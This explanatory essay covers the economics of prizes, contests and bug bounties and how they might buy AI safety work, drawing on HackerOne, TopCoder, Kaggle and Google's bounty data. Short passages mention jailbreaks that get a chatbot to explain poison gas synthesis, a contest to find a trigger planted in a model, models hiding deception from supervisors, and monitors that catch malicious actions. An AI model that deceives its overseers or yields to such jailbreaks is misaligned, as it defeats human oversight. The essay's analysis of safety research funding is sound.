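# Contests and bounties as ways to buy AI safety work

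## What are contests and bounties, and how do they differ from contracts and jobs?

In contests and bounties, an organisation, called the sponsor, pays for work by its results. In a contest, the sponsor announces a task and a prize, and the money goes to the best entry or to the first that reaches a stated target. A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each result that meets published conditions, such as each security flaw an outsider finds in a company's software.

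*10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (Challenge Works, 2026) counts prizes among the oldest forms of innovation policy and defines a challenge prize as "a reward to whoever can first or most effectively solve a problem". Companies now pay large sums in bounties for software security. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* that Microsoft had paid this record sum to 562 researchers, an average of about $35,600 each. According to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have all launched new bounty programmes in the last several years, and interest is growing in using bounties to support AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

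### Four ways to buy the same work

A sponsor that wants a piece of safety research done can hire someone, sign a contract, give a grant or post a prize.

| | What the sponsor pays for | When it pays | Who bears the loss if the work fails | Who chooses the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Time, under the sponsor's direction | As the work goes on | The sponsor | The sponsor |
| Contract | An agreed task or product | On a schedule or on delivery | Either side, depending on the terms | The sponsor |
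| Grant | A project, or a researcher's wider agenda | Mostly in advance | The sponsor | The sponsor, often with expert advice |
| Prize | A result | After the result arrives | The entrants | The entrants, by deciding to enter |

*Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) gives American examples of employment, contracts and grants. The National Institutes of Health employ scientists in their own laboratories. NASA signed a $247.5 million contract with Lockheed Martin to design and test a quiet supersonic aircraft. A National Science Foundation grant paid for the Stanford research on PageRank, the web-page ranking method on which Google was built.

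The contract row covers arrangements that divide risk differently. The sponsor carries most of the risk if it agrees to reimburse the contractor's costs, but the contractor carries it if they agree a fixed price on delivery. NASA used something close to a fixed-price arrangement when it wanted private companies to resupply the International Space Station. It paid fixed sums as companies completed predefined milestones, and Clancy and colleagues credit that design with letting in newcomers such as SpaceX. Such milestone payments fall somewhere between a contract and a prize.

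Economists call paying for work in advance, as salaries and grants do, push funding, and paying after someone has delivered a result, as prizes do, pull funding. According to Delaney's *AI safety prizes*, the reason for a sponsor to prefer pull funding is that it pays only for work that turned out to be valuable. But the entrants then bear the risk of failure. They must cover their own expenses and may earn nothing, and Delaney concedes that some capable people are too poor or too cautious to accept those terms. The sponsor also bears a risk that the table leaves out, which is that if nobody delivers, it keeps its money but loses time.

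### Ranked contests, fixed targets and standing bounties

The words "first or most effectively" in the Challenge Works definition cover two different kinds of competition. One is the ranked contest, in which the sponsor sets a deadline, compares the entries and pays the best. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) describes the standard case, in which a firm posts a problem to a population of independent solvers and gives an award to whoever produces the best solution. The sponsor doesn't need to know in advance how good a solution can be, only how to tell which of two entries is better.

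Kaggle, a website for prediction contests, compares entries automatically. Entrants receive one set of data with the answers and a second set without them, and they submit predictions for the second. Kaggle scores each submission on part of the second set and shows that score on a public leaderboard. It keeps the scores on the rest secret until the deadline, and those decide the final ranking. Entrants do not know which rows belong to which part, so tuning a model to the public score is a poor way to win. The Heritage Health Prize, worth $500,000, used 30 percent of the test data for the public scores and 70 percent for the hidden ones. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) studied 57 large Kaggle contests and found that the average one ran for 82 days, drew 894 teams and offered $30,489, or about $34 per team.

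TopCoder's contests were smaller and more frequent. The company splits a client's software project into pieces, such as a specification, a component or a round of testing, and runs a contest for each. *An Empirical Analysis of Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) reports that 11,122 programmers competed in 1,425 of these contests for 47 clients in 2009, with prizes between $450 and $1,300. A panel of three expert peers, an automatic test suite or both judged the entries.

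A sponsor can give the whole prize to one entrant, a rule known as winner-take-all, or split it among several. Under either rule, online contests usually award the entire pool based on the final ranking, according to *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2025). A best-paper award loosely resembles a ranked contest, but the judges compare work that people may have done for reasons other than winning the award.

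A fixed-target prize goes to the first entrant who does a stated thing. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Such a prize can stay open for years without a winner, in which case the sponsor pays nothing. The sponsor has to define the target far more precisely than in a ranked contest. Clancy and colleagues contrast "work to improve pandemic preparedness", which is specific enough for a grant, with a vaccine that is at least 75 percent effective against two genera of coronavirus. If the target is vague, the sponsor can claim that the winner fell short and keep the money. Entrants can foresee this and will put in less work.

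The sponsor of a bounty publishes a table of rewards and pays for results as they arrive, with no deadline and no single winner. Amounts depend on severity. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that OpenAI reserves its highest payments for exceptional critical findings. Public programmes accept reports from anyone, while private ones admit only selected researchers. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) described how GitHub, which hosts software projects, moved to running one of each after a flood of AI-generated reports.

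A bounty can pay out many times, but it is winner-take-all for each bug. According to Rao's *Does it matter who submitted the finding first?*, only the first valid report of an issue can earn money in a bounty on the security platform Cantina. In the platform's timed competitions, the order of submission does not affect a finding's score. Bounty participants therefore compete separately for each bug, without knowing which bugs exist or who else is looking for them.

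Some sponsors make exceptions to the rule and give later reporters part of the reward. When one mistake recurs across a whole system (a systemic flaw), HackerOne, a platform that hosts bounties for many sponsors, advises full payment for the reports that first establish the pattern, typically three.

### The life of a bounty report

In a hypothetical example, a researcher notices that changing a number in a web shop's URL lets her read another customer's order. The shop runs a bounty on HackerOne.

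A researcher who finds a software flaw and hopes to claim a bounty should first read the programme's rules. *The Rules of Engagement for Bug Bounty Programs* (Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) examined the rules of 111 programmes on HackerOne as of January 2016. Sponsors listed which sites and products were in scope, excluded others (typically sites hosted by a third party), and named kinds of flaw they would not pay for. Many forbade or limited automated scanning. Some barred researchers from touching other users' accounts, so it is safer for her to reproduce the flaw with two accounts of her own. Breaking the rules can cost her the reward or bring a lawsuit. Even if she follows them, she may have no guaranteed minimum payment, since 52 of the 112 public programmes then on the site promised none.

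She writes up the steps that reproduce the flaw and submits them. The report then goes through triage, where incoming reports are checked, graded and de-duplicated. The sponsor can do all of this alone or buy help from the platform. HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* describes the paid service. An AI system usually reviews a new report within 5 to 15 minutes. It may forward the report to human analysts, ask the researcher for more information or, when it has enough confidence, close the report as a duplicate or spam. An analyst then reviews the remaining reports and writes the sponsor a summary of each, with clear steps to reproduce the problem. If the researcher doesn't answer an analyst's questions within 30 days, the report closes automatically.

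If a researcher reports a real flaw that somebody else reported the day before, her report is a duplicate, however well she wrote it. HackerOne's *Report States* applies the same label when the sponsor's own staff already knew of the problem, so she can lose out even if no other outside researcher has reported it. The sponsor decides whether to let her read the earlier report. If it refuses, it can give her just the original report's number, and she has to take its word that hers is a duplicate. HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports* recommends that sponsors at least link the two reports, for accountability.

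A researcher whose report earns no money instead gets a small change in her reputation score on HackerOne. A report that leads to a fix adds 7 points, and a duplicate of such a report adds 2. A report with no reproducible flaw subtracts 5, as does a duplicate of one, and spam subtracts 10. These deductions are the main penalty HackerOne lists for wasting a sponsor's time.

If she was first, the analyst then suggests a severity, using a standard industry formula called CVSS, and an amount from the sponsor's reward table. GitLab, a company that makes tools for programmers, asks its staff in its internal instructions, *HackerOne Process*, to "trust but verify" the platform's validation, check again for duplicates and scope, and calculate the severity themselves. Google runs its own programme without an outside platform, and the amounts in its table are maximums. Wang and colleagues write that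 Google's reviewers adjust these amounts for factors such as how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how good the report is, and that most reports to Google lead to no bug.

The sponsor then approves the reward, and the platform handles the payment. The sponsor's engineers fix the shop and may ask the researcher to test the fix before they mark the report as resolved.

In a bounty, the sponsor who owes the money also decides what a finding is worth, after the researcher has done the work and handed it over. Sponsors' rules often give them the final say. An employee or a contractor would have agreed on the price first. Wang and colleagues point out that a bounty involves no contract, explicit or implicit, for the researcher's time, and that the link between effort and pay depends heavily on skill and luck.

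### What an AI safety sponsor would be buying

Everything above assumes that the sponsor can recognise a good result. In AI safety, the sponsor's ability to do this varies a great deal with the kind of work.

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means attacking a system with permission to find its failures. A tester might discover a jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should block, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison gas. The sponsor can rerun the input within minutes, which makes red teaming the safety task closest to an ordinary bug bounty. Jailbreaks are somewhat harder to verify than ordinary bugs, because the same input may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and because someone who knows chemistry has to judge whether the poison gas instructions would work. A universal jailbreak, which works across many requests,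 takes longer to confirm than a single success.

Datasets and evaluations are materials for training and measuring models. An example would be 500 questions that test whether a model admits ignorance or invents an answer, with the correct responses and a scoring program. A sponsor can quickly check whether the program runs and the answers are right, but may need months to learn whether a high score means that the model is honest or only that it has learned to spot this style of question.

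A funder who offers a prize for building a test is buying something different from one who offers a prize for doing well on an existing test. Delaney suggests the second kind for AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its users. Entrants would use a weak model to build a supervisor that could catch a stronger model's malicious actions with a set reliability and a set amount of computing power. Scoring the entries would be easy once someone had done the harder work of designing the benchmark.

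Alignment research asks how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A typical product is a paper that proposes a training method to stop models from deceiving their supervisors and supports it with experiments. Sponsors have the most trouble judging this kind of work, because a method that works on current models may fail on more capable ones, and a model that had learned to hide its deception could produce the same results. Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as their example of a problem that a funder can name without being able to specify a solution. Delaney is also pessimistic about writing a detailed technical prize for alignment.

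Some work in the field is easier to check, such as mathematical proofs and puzzles with a planted answer. Delaney cites a $50,000 competition in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hid a trigger in a publicly downloadable model and asked entrants to identify it. The judges could recognise the right answer because they had planted it, so they were not paying to learn it. Any research value in such a prize comes from the methods entrants invent and the people discovered through it.

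We can judge any of these prizes by how much effort it draws, how good the best result is, how much work entrants duplicate, and what they hold back. Effort is a concern because most entrants will earn nothing. The best result matters because a contest sponsor often uses only the winning entry, so many mediocre entries may do no harm beyond the time it takes to read them. The second researcher to report the web shop's flaw duplicated work, spending hours on something the shop already knew. A Kaggle team has little reason to share a clever method before the deadline, and a bounty hunter may hold back a flaw if she expects a higher reward next month or a better price from another buyer. Economists' models of contests address effort more than the other three.

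## How does a prize change how hard people work and who enters?

Economists' simplest model of a contest works like a raffle. Each dollar's worth of time or money that entrants spend on their entries buys one ticket, and the sponsor draws the winner. The raffle represents any contest in which extra work raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it, because judges make mistakes or a weaker approach gets lucky. Economists call these Tullock contests, after Gordon Tullock, who introduced the rule in 1980.

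### What each entrant spends

Suppose n identical people compete for a prize of V dollars. They are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payout, so a 1-in-50 chance of $25,000 is worth $500 to them. An entrant who spends x while her rivals together spend S wins with probability x/(x + S). Her expected profit is

V · x/(x + S) − x

An extra dollar of spending raises her expected winnings by V · S/(x + S)². She goes on spending while this is more than the dollar it costs her and stops when the two are equal. Since the entrants are identical, they all end up spending the same amount, so S = (n − 1)x. Substituting this gives

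x = V(n − 1)/n²

With a $25,000 prize and five entrants, each spends $4,000. With 50 entrants, each spends $490, because if all 50 spent $4,000, an extra dollar would bring any one of them only about 12 cents in expected winnings. Having ten times as many entrants raises total spending from $20,000 to $24,500, so the sponsor gets 22.5 percent more work, in much smaller pieces. Total spending never reaches the value of the prize, however many people enter.

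The same formula determines how many people enter. Each entrant's expected profit is V/n², which is $1,000 with five entrants and $10 with 50. Suppose that reading the rules and setting up the software takes $100 worth of time. A sixteenth entrant would then expect to lose money, so only 15 people would enter. To double that number, the sponsor would have to quadruple the prize. Terwiesch and Xu find the same square-root relationship in one of their models, and they suggest that a sponsor who benefits from having many entrants might do better by paying part of their fixed costs. In AI safety, that could mean providing free computing time or a working test environment. When entrants differ in expertise, fixed costs keep out the least expert first.

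I would be a mistake to lean too hard on the exact numbers, because they depend on what kind of luck is involved.

In *The Shape of Luck and Competition in Tournaments*, Ryvkin and Drugov (2019) derive the raffle formula as a special case of a more general model, in which an entry's quality depends on effort and luck, and the best entry wins. Effort affects who wins only when the finish against the best rival is close. As more people enter, the best rival's luck becomes more extreme. If extreme luck is rare, close finishes at the top become rare too, and everyone works less hard. If all amounts of luck within a range are equally likely, the number of rivals doesn't affect how hard each person works. When luck has a heavy tail, so that results far above the average are fairly common, even total effort can fall as more people enter. They write that every prediction about the effect of competition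 on effort reverses under some distribution of luck.

### What a larger crowd adds

A sponsor who uses only the winning entry has a reason to want many entrants, even if each works less. Suppose the quality of each entry is random, with an average of 1. The best entry is likely to be better when there are more entries, and how much better depends on the distribution of quality.

| Distribution of quality (average of 1) | Expected best of 5 | Expected best of 50 |
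|---|---|---|
| Uniform, between 0 and 2 | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| Exponential | 2.28 | 4.50 |
| Pareto with exponent 2 (heavy tail) | 2.03 | 6.28 |

In the exponential case, the expected best score among n entries is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, so the fifth entrant adds 0.2 and the fiftieth adds 0.02. In the uniform case, no entry can score above 2, and the expected best of five is already most of the way to that limit. In the Pareto case, most entries score below average and a few score enormously higher, so a sponsor with five entries will probably miss those few.

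In a real contest, adding entrants gives the sponsor more draws but less effort per draw. The raffle model allows an exact comparison because it is equivalent to a contest in which quality equals spending multiplied by a heavy-tailed random factor. The quality of the winning entry is then proportional to the entrants' total spending. A typical winner from 50 people who spend $490 each is 22.5 percent better than one from five people who spend $4,000 each, a much smaller advantage than the table suggests.

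Terwiesch and Xu study which problems suit open contests. If a firm wants a logo, entrants can't know its taste in advance. If it wants a pill that reduces grey hair, nobody knows which compound will work until someone tests it. In both cases, Terwiesch and Xu find that a sponsor who cares only about the best entry should let everyone enter. Adapting an existing production process to a new factory is more predictable because the result depends on expertise and effort. For that kind of problem, a larger field helps only by making it more likely that an expert enters, and they conclude that open entry is worthwhile if expertise varies enough.

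On predictable problems, a larger field makes very able entrants work harder and middling entrants ease off, according to Körpeoğlu and Cho's *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*. A larger field tends to contain a better runner-up, so a very able entrant has to work harder to stay ahead. Körpeoğlu and Cho note that data from TopCoder show the same pattern among strong entrants. They also found mistakes in the mathematics of Terwiesch and Xu, who had argued that every entrant works less as the field grows. Since the winner usually comes from the top of the field, open entry is the best choice more often than Terwiesch and Xu claimed.

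The argument for a crowd is weaker if the sponsor uses more than the winning entry. Terwiesch and Xu note that a research department would rather have 100 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 101 good ones, while a sales manager would prefer 101 good salespeople. A sponsor who commissions 500 test questions from many contributors is more like the sales manager. Inviting more people to search for one hidden thing, such as a software flaw, can also lower the chance that anyone finds it, as *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) shows.

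Entrants can also choose how much risk to take. Gross and Bergstrom (2025) modelled scientists who compete for scarce rewards such as prizes and jobs, and found that even a little competition leads to much riskier research. If second place pays nothing, a project that reliably produces a decent result is unlikely to be worthwhile. Gross and Bergstrom think this risk-taking may be useful in science, where other incentives favour cautious work. Riskier research would suit a sponsor looking for a new alignment method better than one who needs a dependable dataset.

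### When a small field is better

Older models of contests mostly recommend limiting entry. According to Terwiesch and Xu, Taylor (1995) argued for restricting entry to research contests, and Fullerton and McAfee (1999) and Che and Gale (2003) argued for allowing as few as two entrants. Two equal rivals each have a 50 percent chance of winning, which is enough to make both work hard. If effort largely determines the result, a third entrant mostly discourages the other two.

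As a rough rule, contests should have few entrants when the problem is predictable and many when it is uncertain. But luck also matters in Taylor's contests, where entrants pay for one random attempt after another and submit the best. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) studies this kind of competition and finds that the best number of entrants depends on how long each one can keep trying.

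Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that when entrants can make unlimited attempts, two is the best number of entrants for any distribution of quality. If an attempt costs $100 and the prize is $25,000, each entrant decides how good an attempt must be before she stops. In equilibrium, the share of attempts good enough to stop at equals the number of entrants times the cost of an attempt, divided by the prize. With two entrants, each stops once she has an attempt in the top 0.8 percent, which takes 125 attempts on average. With 50 entrants, each stops at the top 20 percent, which takes five. In both cases the entrants together make an average of 250 attempts and spend $25,000, the whole value of the prize. But the winning entry is slightly better with two entrants, beating 99.73 percent of possible attempts on average, compared with 99.61 percent with 50.

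Their conclusion changes if each entrant has time for only a few attempts. No entrant can then search very far alone, and the sponsor does better with more entrants if the distribution of quality has a heavy enough tail. Ozdenoren and Erkurt compare this to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that funded many Covid vaccine candidates in parallel under time pressure. They also correct an error in Taylor's paper, which said that an extra rival always makes entrants settle for lower quality. When attempts are cheap but limited, an extra rival can make entrants hold out for higher quality, because a mediocre entry is less likely to win.

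An automated search for the single best jailbreak, where each extra attempt costs a few cents, looks like the unlimited case. A six-month alignment contest in which testing one idea takes three months looks like the limited case, so the argument for open entry is stronger for that contest. The size of the prize should also depend on the chance of an exceptional result. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model, raising the quality of every possible attempt by the same amount doesn't change the optimal prize, but a heavier upper tail in the distribution of quality raises it.

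Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*, give another argument for a small field. They prove that a two-person winner-take-all contest produces the highest individual effort, and that its advantage over an open contest grows with the logarithm of the number of people who register. They make the strong assumption that the sponsor can see how able every registrant is and admit the best two. They consider this reasonable because sponsors can read CVs and competition records.

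I doubt that many AI safety sponsors could do it.

Track records in AI safety are short, and a sponsor often posts a prize because it doesn't know who can solve the problem. If it could reliably pick the two best people, it could hire them. Liu and colleagues also assume that the sponsor wants effort itself and that luck doesn't affect the result, so their sponsor loses nothing by giving up the extra chances of a good result that more entrants would bring. Fullerton and McAfee's sponsor auctions the places instead, but an auction requires people to pay before they have earned anything.

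### One prize or several

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how a sponsor should divide £100 between the winner and the runner-up of a competition, and proposed a ratio of three to one. Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, point out that he never said what the sponsor was trying to achieve, which makes his answer somewhat arbitrary. They assume that the sponsor wants the greatest total effort, that each entrant's ability is known only to that entrant, and that whoever makes the most effort always wins.

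In Moldovanu and Sela's model, the best number of prizes depends on how the cost of effort grows. If costs are linear, the fiftieth hour of work costs the entrant as much as the first. If they are concave, later hours cost less than earlier ones, and if they are convex, later hours cost more. Moldovanu and Sela prove that a single prize is best with linear or concave costs, whatever the distribution of ability. With convex costs, several prizes may be better.

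Moving money from first prize to second makes the ablest entrants work less, because they lose less by missing first place. Middling and weak entrants work harder, because second place is the prize they have a realistic chance of winning. If effort has linear costs, meaning each extra hour is as hard as the last, the ablest entrants' effort falls by more than the others' rises. If it has convex costs, meaning each extra hour is harder than the last, the increase among middling entrants can be larger, because the ablest are already working so hard that a bigger first prize gets little more out of them. Convex costs seem plausible for someone who enters a safety contest on top of a full-time job, since her tenth hour of work in a weekend is harder to find than her first.

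Risk aversion is another reason to divide the money. Imagine an entrant with $10,000 in savings who values wealth by its square root, a common way to model risk aversion. A 1-in-50 chance of $25,000 is worth about $351 to her, although its average payout is $500. If the sponsor offers five prizes of $5,000 instead, her chance of winning one is 1 in 10 and the gamble is worth about $455. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni et al., 2021) cites a result by Glazer and Hassin (1988) that when entrants value each extra dollar of prize money less than the last, the sponsor should give equal prizes to everyone except the person in last place.

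Luck can lead to the same extreme. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) finds that a single prize draws the most total effort when luck is light-tailed, as with a bell curve, and that sharing the prize money works better as the tail gets heavier. Entrants work hardest when a little more effort could move them up a rank. With heavy-tailed luck, the winner is usually far ahead of everybody else, so a little more effort rarely changes who comes first. The gaps lower down are smaller, so prizes there give people more reason to work. When luck follows an exponential distribution, which is the border between the two cases, any division of the prize money draws the same effort as long as last place gets nothing. Ozdenoren and Erkurt find the same result in their contests with unlimited attempts.

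These results mostly concern total effort, and a sponsor who wants one outstanding entry has more reason to keep a single prize. Terwiesch and Xu find that a single prize is best for design and trial-and-error problems if entrants are risk-neutral. When Liu and colleagues have the sponsor maximize total effort instead of the highest individual effort, a two-person contest is no longer best. With linear costs, the sponsor should shortlist up to about 32 percent of a very large field and pay everyone on the shortlist the same amount, except the person who comes last. A sponsor who wants many people to test a model thoroughly is closer to maximizing total effort than to seeking one brilliant paper.

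### Contests that compete for the same people

So far we have considered only one contest at a time. In practice, a person who spends a month on a safety prize can't spend that month on a Kaggle contest, so sponsors have to attract entrants as well as motivate them.

The raffle model gives a rough idea of what a larger prize achieves. Suppose 60 identical people choose between a $100,000 contest and a $25,000 contest. They sort themselves until each entrant's expected profit, V/n², is the same in both. Forty enter the larger contest and 20 the smaller, each expecting to make $62.50, so a prize four times as large attracts twice as many entrants.

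Deng, Gafni and colleagues find that a sponsor who wants the most total effort doesn't gain by making its contest more generous to attract entrants, for instance by spreading the money so that they can earn something with less work. In their model, each sponsor announces its rules and each entrant then picks one contest. It is an equilibrium for every sponsor to use the rules that would draw the most effort if its contest were the only one, so none gains by switching to more generous rules. The effort a sponsor gets equals the prize minus the entrants' profit. More generous rules increase that profit, and the extra entrants they attract don't make up for the loss.

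Sponsors who want the best single entry may have to offer more than one prize. Deng, Gafni and colleagues describe a model by Stouras and colleagues (2020) in which, if quality responds strongly to effort, attracting entrants matters more than making them work, so sponsors offer several prizes. If quality responds weakly to effort, a single prize is better.

*Competition among Parallel Contests* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies entrants who privately know how skilled they are and sponsors who want to attract the most valuable ones. The earlier result about effort no longer applies in this setting. Even a sponsor who knows exactly what its rivals are offering has no known fast way to find its own best offer exactly, although the paper provides a good approximation. The paper also finds that a sponsor gains nothing by splitting its budget across several contests. In a related model by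 DiPalantino and Vojnovic (2009), which Gersbach and colleagues summarise, the most skilled people enter the contests with the largest rewards. A small safety prize could therefore attract many entrants but not the people its sponsor most wanted.

Whether sponsors should stop entrants from joining other contests is less clear. The Gates Foundation allows people to submit to only one of its contests, but Deng, Gafni and colleagues cite work by Körpeoğlu and colleagues (2017) in which sponsors often benefit when people enter several at once.

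### Assumptions that fail in safety work

Risk neutrality is probably the least realistic assumption. In the contest with 50 entrants, each person spends $490, has a 98 percent chance of losing it all, and makes an average profit of $10. Someone might accept those odds for a weekend's work, but they are much harder to accept for six months of research, when the stake is half a year's salary. The people who still enter will tend to have savings, a job that lets them work on the problem anyway, or a reason besides money. The formulas will overstate how much effort a prize draws from everyone else.

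The models also assume that people know a lot about ability. Moldovanu and Sela's entrants know their own ability and how ability is distributed among potential entrants, though not how able their particular rivals are. In a young field, a talented newcomer may have no idea whether she is in the top 1 percent or the bottom half. If she overestimates her rivals, she will stay away, and the sponsor will lose the kind of unknown person an open contest is supposed to find.

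Entrants may not know how many rivals they have. Ryvkin and Drugov note that 40,000 teams registered for the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations, but many were inactive. A sponsor could reduce this uncertainty by publishing the number of active teams, which is easier than resolving uncertainty about ability. Deng, Gafni and colleagues cite a finding by Myerson and Wärneryd (2006) that total effort is generally higher when entrants know how many others are competing.

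Finally, the sponsor has to be able to judge quality. Terwiesch and Xu assume that it can score every entry on a single scale, which is reasonable for a prediction contest but doubtful for a paper on deceptive models. A general version of Tullock's rule shows how poor judging affects effort. It raises each entrant's spending to a power r before calculating her chance of winning, and a lower r means that the better entry wins less reliably. Equilibrium spending is proportional to r. If r falls from 1 to 1/2, the five entrants competing for $25,000 spend $2,000 each instead of $4,000. If r is zero, the judges choose at random and nobody spends anything. When r is 1/2, doubling the prize to $50,000 would bring spending back to $4,000 each, but the judges would be no better at picking the best entry.

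## Do more rivals or more money bring better work?

The best field evidence on rivalry comes from the weekly algorithm contests that TopCoder runs alongside its work for clients. Several hundred programmers log in at once and have 75 minutes to solve three puzzles. TopCoder splits them into rooms of up to 20 and ranks each programmer against the others in her room. Automatic tests check every program, and correct ones earn more points the faster they were written.

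All the rooms get the same puzzles, but they differ in size because a few hundred people rarely divide evenly into twenties and some who register never turn up. These differences have little to do with how good the programmers are, so comparing the rooms is much like running an experiment. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) compared rooms that had faced the same puzzle. Its data cover 645 puzzles from 2001 to 2007 and 9,661 contests, where a contest is one puzzle in one room. Almost every room had between 15 and 20 people.

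### Five more people in the room

Each extra rival lowered the average score, typically 283, by 4.63 points. Going from 15 people to 20 would lower it by about 23 points, or 8 percent. In the raffle model, the same change makes each entrant spend 24 percent less. But points and dollars of effort are different measures, and these programmers had already set aside their 75 minutes before they saw how many people they were competing against, so they could only cut back on concentration.

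The winning score fell by 0.88 points per extra rival, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. A larger group was more likely to include someone with an excellent answer, which roughly made up for everyone else trying less hard.

In theory, extra entrants help most when nobody knows which approach will work. TopCoder's designers label each puzzle with the fields it draws on, such as geometry or graph theory, and Boudreau and colleagues used the number of labels to measure uncertainty. Puzzles with one label usually have a standard method, while those with several seldom do. One single-label puzzle was about stacking playing cards into a bridge over the edge of a table, and 82 percent of its 264 submissions were correct. A puzzle with several labels involved calculating the chance that a basketball team would get into position and score against defenders, and 47 of the 338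 people who opened it solved it.

On single-field puzzles, each extra rival cut the average score by 8.07 points and the winning score by 5.46. On puzzles that combined fields, each extra rival cut the average by 2.32 points but raised the winning score by 2.19. The difference between the two kinds of puzzle is statistically significant, but judging by the standard errors, the 2.19-point gain could easily be zero. It is therefore safer to conclude that extra rivals did not lower the winning score on puzzles that combined fields than that they raised it.

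These numbers also cover a narrow range, from rooms of 15 entrants to rooms of 20, so a sponsor choosing between five entrants and 50 would be extrapolating a long way. However, Boudreau and colleagues also ran some special contests with smaller and larger rooms, and found about the same effect on the average score.

### Strong and weak coders

An average can hide people who respond in opposite ways. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 coders in 755 TopCoder rooms between 2005 and 2007. They chose contests that paid cash to the top two coders in each room, with an average payment of $110. TopCoder assigned coders to these rooms at random and had rated each coder's skill based on earlier contests.

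When a contest room grew from 17 people to 19, the weakest coders scored about the same, middling coders scored lower, and the very best scored higher. Only about 5 percent of the observations came from coders skilled enough to score higher in the larger room.

Moldovanu and Sela's model predicts this pattern, including the split between very able and middling entrants that Körpeoğlu and Cho describe. Another rival changes little for the weakest coders, who were almost certain to lose anyway.

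The earlier TopCoder study doesn't necessarily contradict this, even though high scores fell most there. Each extra rival lowered the 90th-percentile score by 9.39 points but the median by only 1.68. In a room of 20, the 90th-percentile score belongs to whoever came second or third on that puzzle, who isn't necessarily among the best 5 percent of coders. The scale may also exaggerate the difference, since many coders scored zero and couldn't score any lower.

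Boudreau and colleagues then fitted the model to their data and used it to simulate other designs. Enlarging the rooms from 14 people to 25 lowered the average score by 41 points and raised the maximum by 386. That maximum appears to be the predicted score of the most skilled coder on the platform, and most rooms don't contain anyone that skilled. This would explain why the simulated gain is so much larger than any in the direct comparison of winning scores.

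Larger rooms also save money, because each room has its own prizes. If TopCoder puts 25 people in each room instead of 14, the same crowd fills 44 percent fewer rooms. In the simulation, spending the savings on bigger prizes raised the average score by 113 points instead of lowering it, and raised the maximum by 1,096.

Sorting coders by ability had a large effect too. Splitting the upper of TopCoder's two divisions into equal halves and giving more of the prize money to the stronger half raised the top score by about 1,226 points without extra spending. Getting the same gain from money alone would have required raising prizes by more than 66 percent. A sponsor can sort entrants this way only if it knows how good they are, as TopCoder does because its coders enter dozens of contests.

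### Google triples its top reward

Google had kept the rewards in its main bug bounty largely unchanged since 2013. In July 2024 it raised the highest reward for a flaw in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010, but barely changed rewards for its least important products. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, used the company's private records to study the effects of this change.

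They used an event study, which compares outcomes before and after a change on a known date. They counted the bugs reported in the 18 months before the increase and in the six months from July to December 2024. They left out 2025 because that year other companies raised their rewards and bug hunters took up AI tools. After removing duplicates and bugs from special grants or live events, they had 957 bugs from 487 researchers.

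In a simple before-and-after comparison, an existing trend can look like an effect. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues fitted one line to the monthly counts before July and another to the counts afterwards. A gap between the lines in July would suggest that the new rewards had an immediate effect, and a steeper second line would suggest a delayed one, which is plausible because a serious bug can take months to find. They also looked at two other Google bounty programmes, one for abuse of its services and one for open-source software, whose rewards had stayed about the same since 2022. These comparison programmes received 367 bugs from 199 researchers, and very few people took part in both groups.

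The main programme's total rose 37 percent, from 35.38 bugs a month to 48.33. The comparison programmes rose 11 percent, which could be chance. But the evidence that higher rewards raised the main programme's total is weak. Their estimated effect was an extra 13 bugs a month, with a 95 percent interval from a fall of 2.5 to a rise of 28.6. Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, and the publicity may have drawn reports. When Wang and colleagues left out cloud bugs, which had been about 40 percent of the programme, the total no longer rose.

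The results for valuable bugs are more convincing, and they held when cloud bugs were excluded. Wang and colleagues measured value by tier, severity and merit. A bug's tier depends on which product it affects, and the top tier covers products where a flaw would have global impact. Severity describes how damaging the attack is. Merit is a mark that Google's reviewers give to reports of exceptional quality.

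For each kind of bug, they calculated a supply elasticity, which is the percentage change in bugs received divided by the percentage change in the average reward. If a sponsor doubles its rewards and gets 20 percent more bugs, the elasticity is 0.2.

| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Supply elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.38 | 48.33 | 0.21 |
| Top-tier products | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 |
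| Exceptional reports | 1.50 | 4.67 | 1.34 |
| High or critical severity | about 10 | about 16 | 0.24 |

### Why the elasticities differ so much

Much of the difference comes from the starting points. Google received about three more top-tier bugs a month and five or six more high-severity ones. But three extra bugs on a base of 0.33 is an increase of 900 percent, while five or six on a base of ten is a little over 50 percent. The average payment for a top-tier bug rose by 124 percent, from $7,417 to $16,626, and dividing 900 by 124 gives the elasticity of 7.24.

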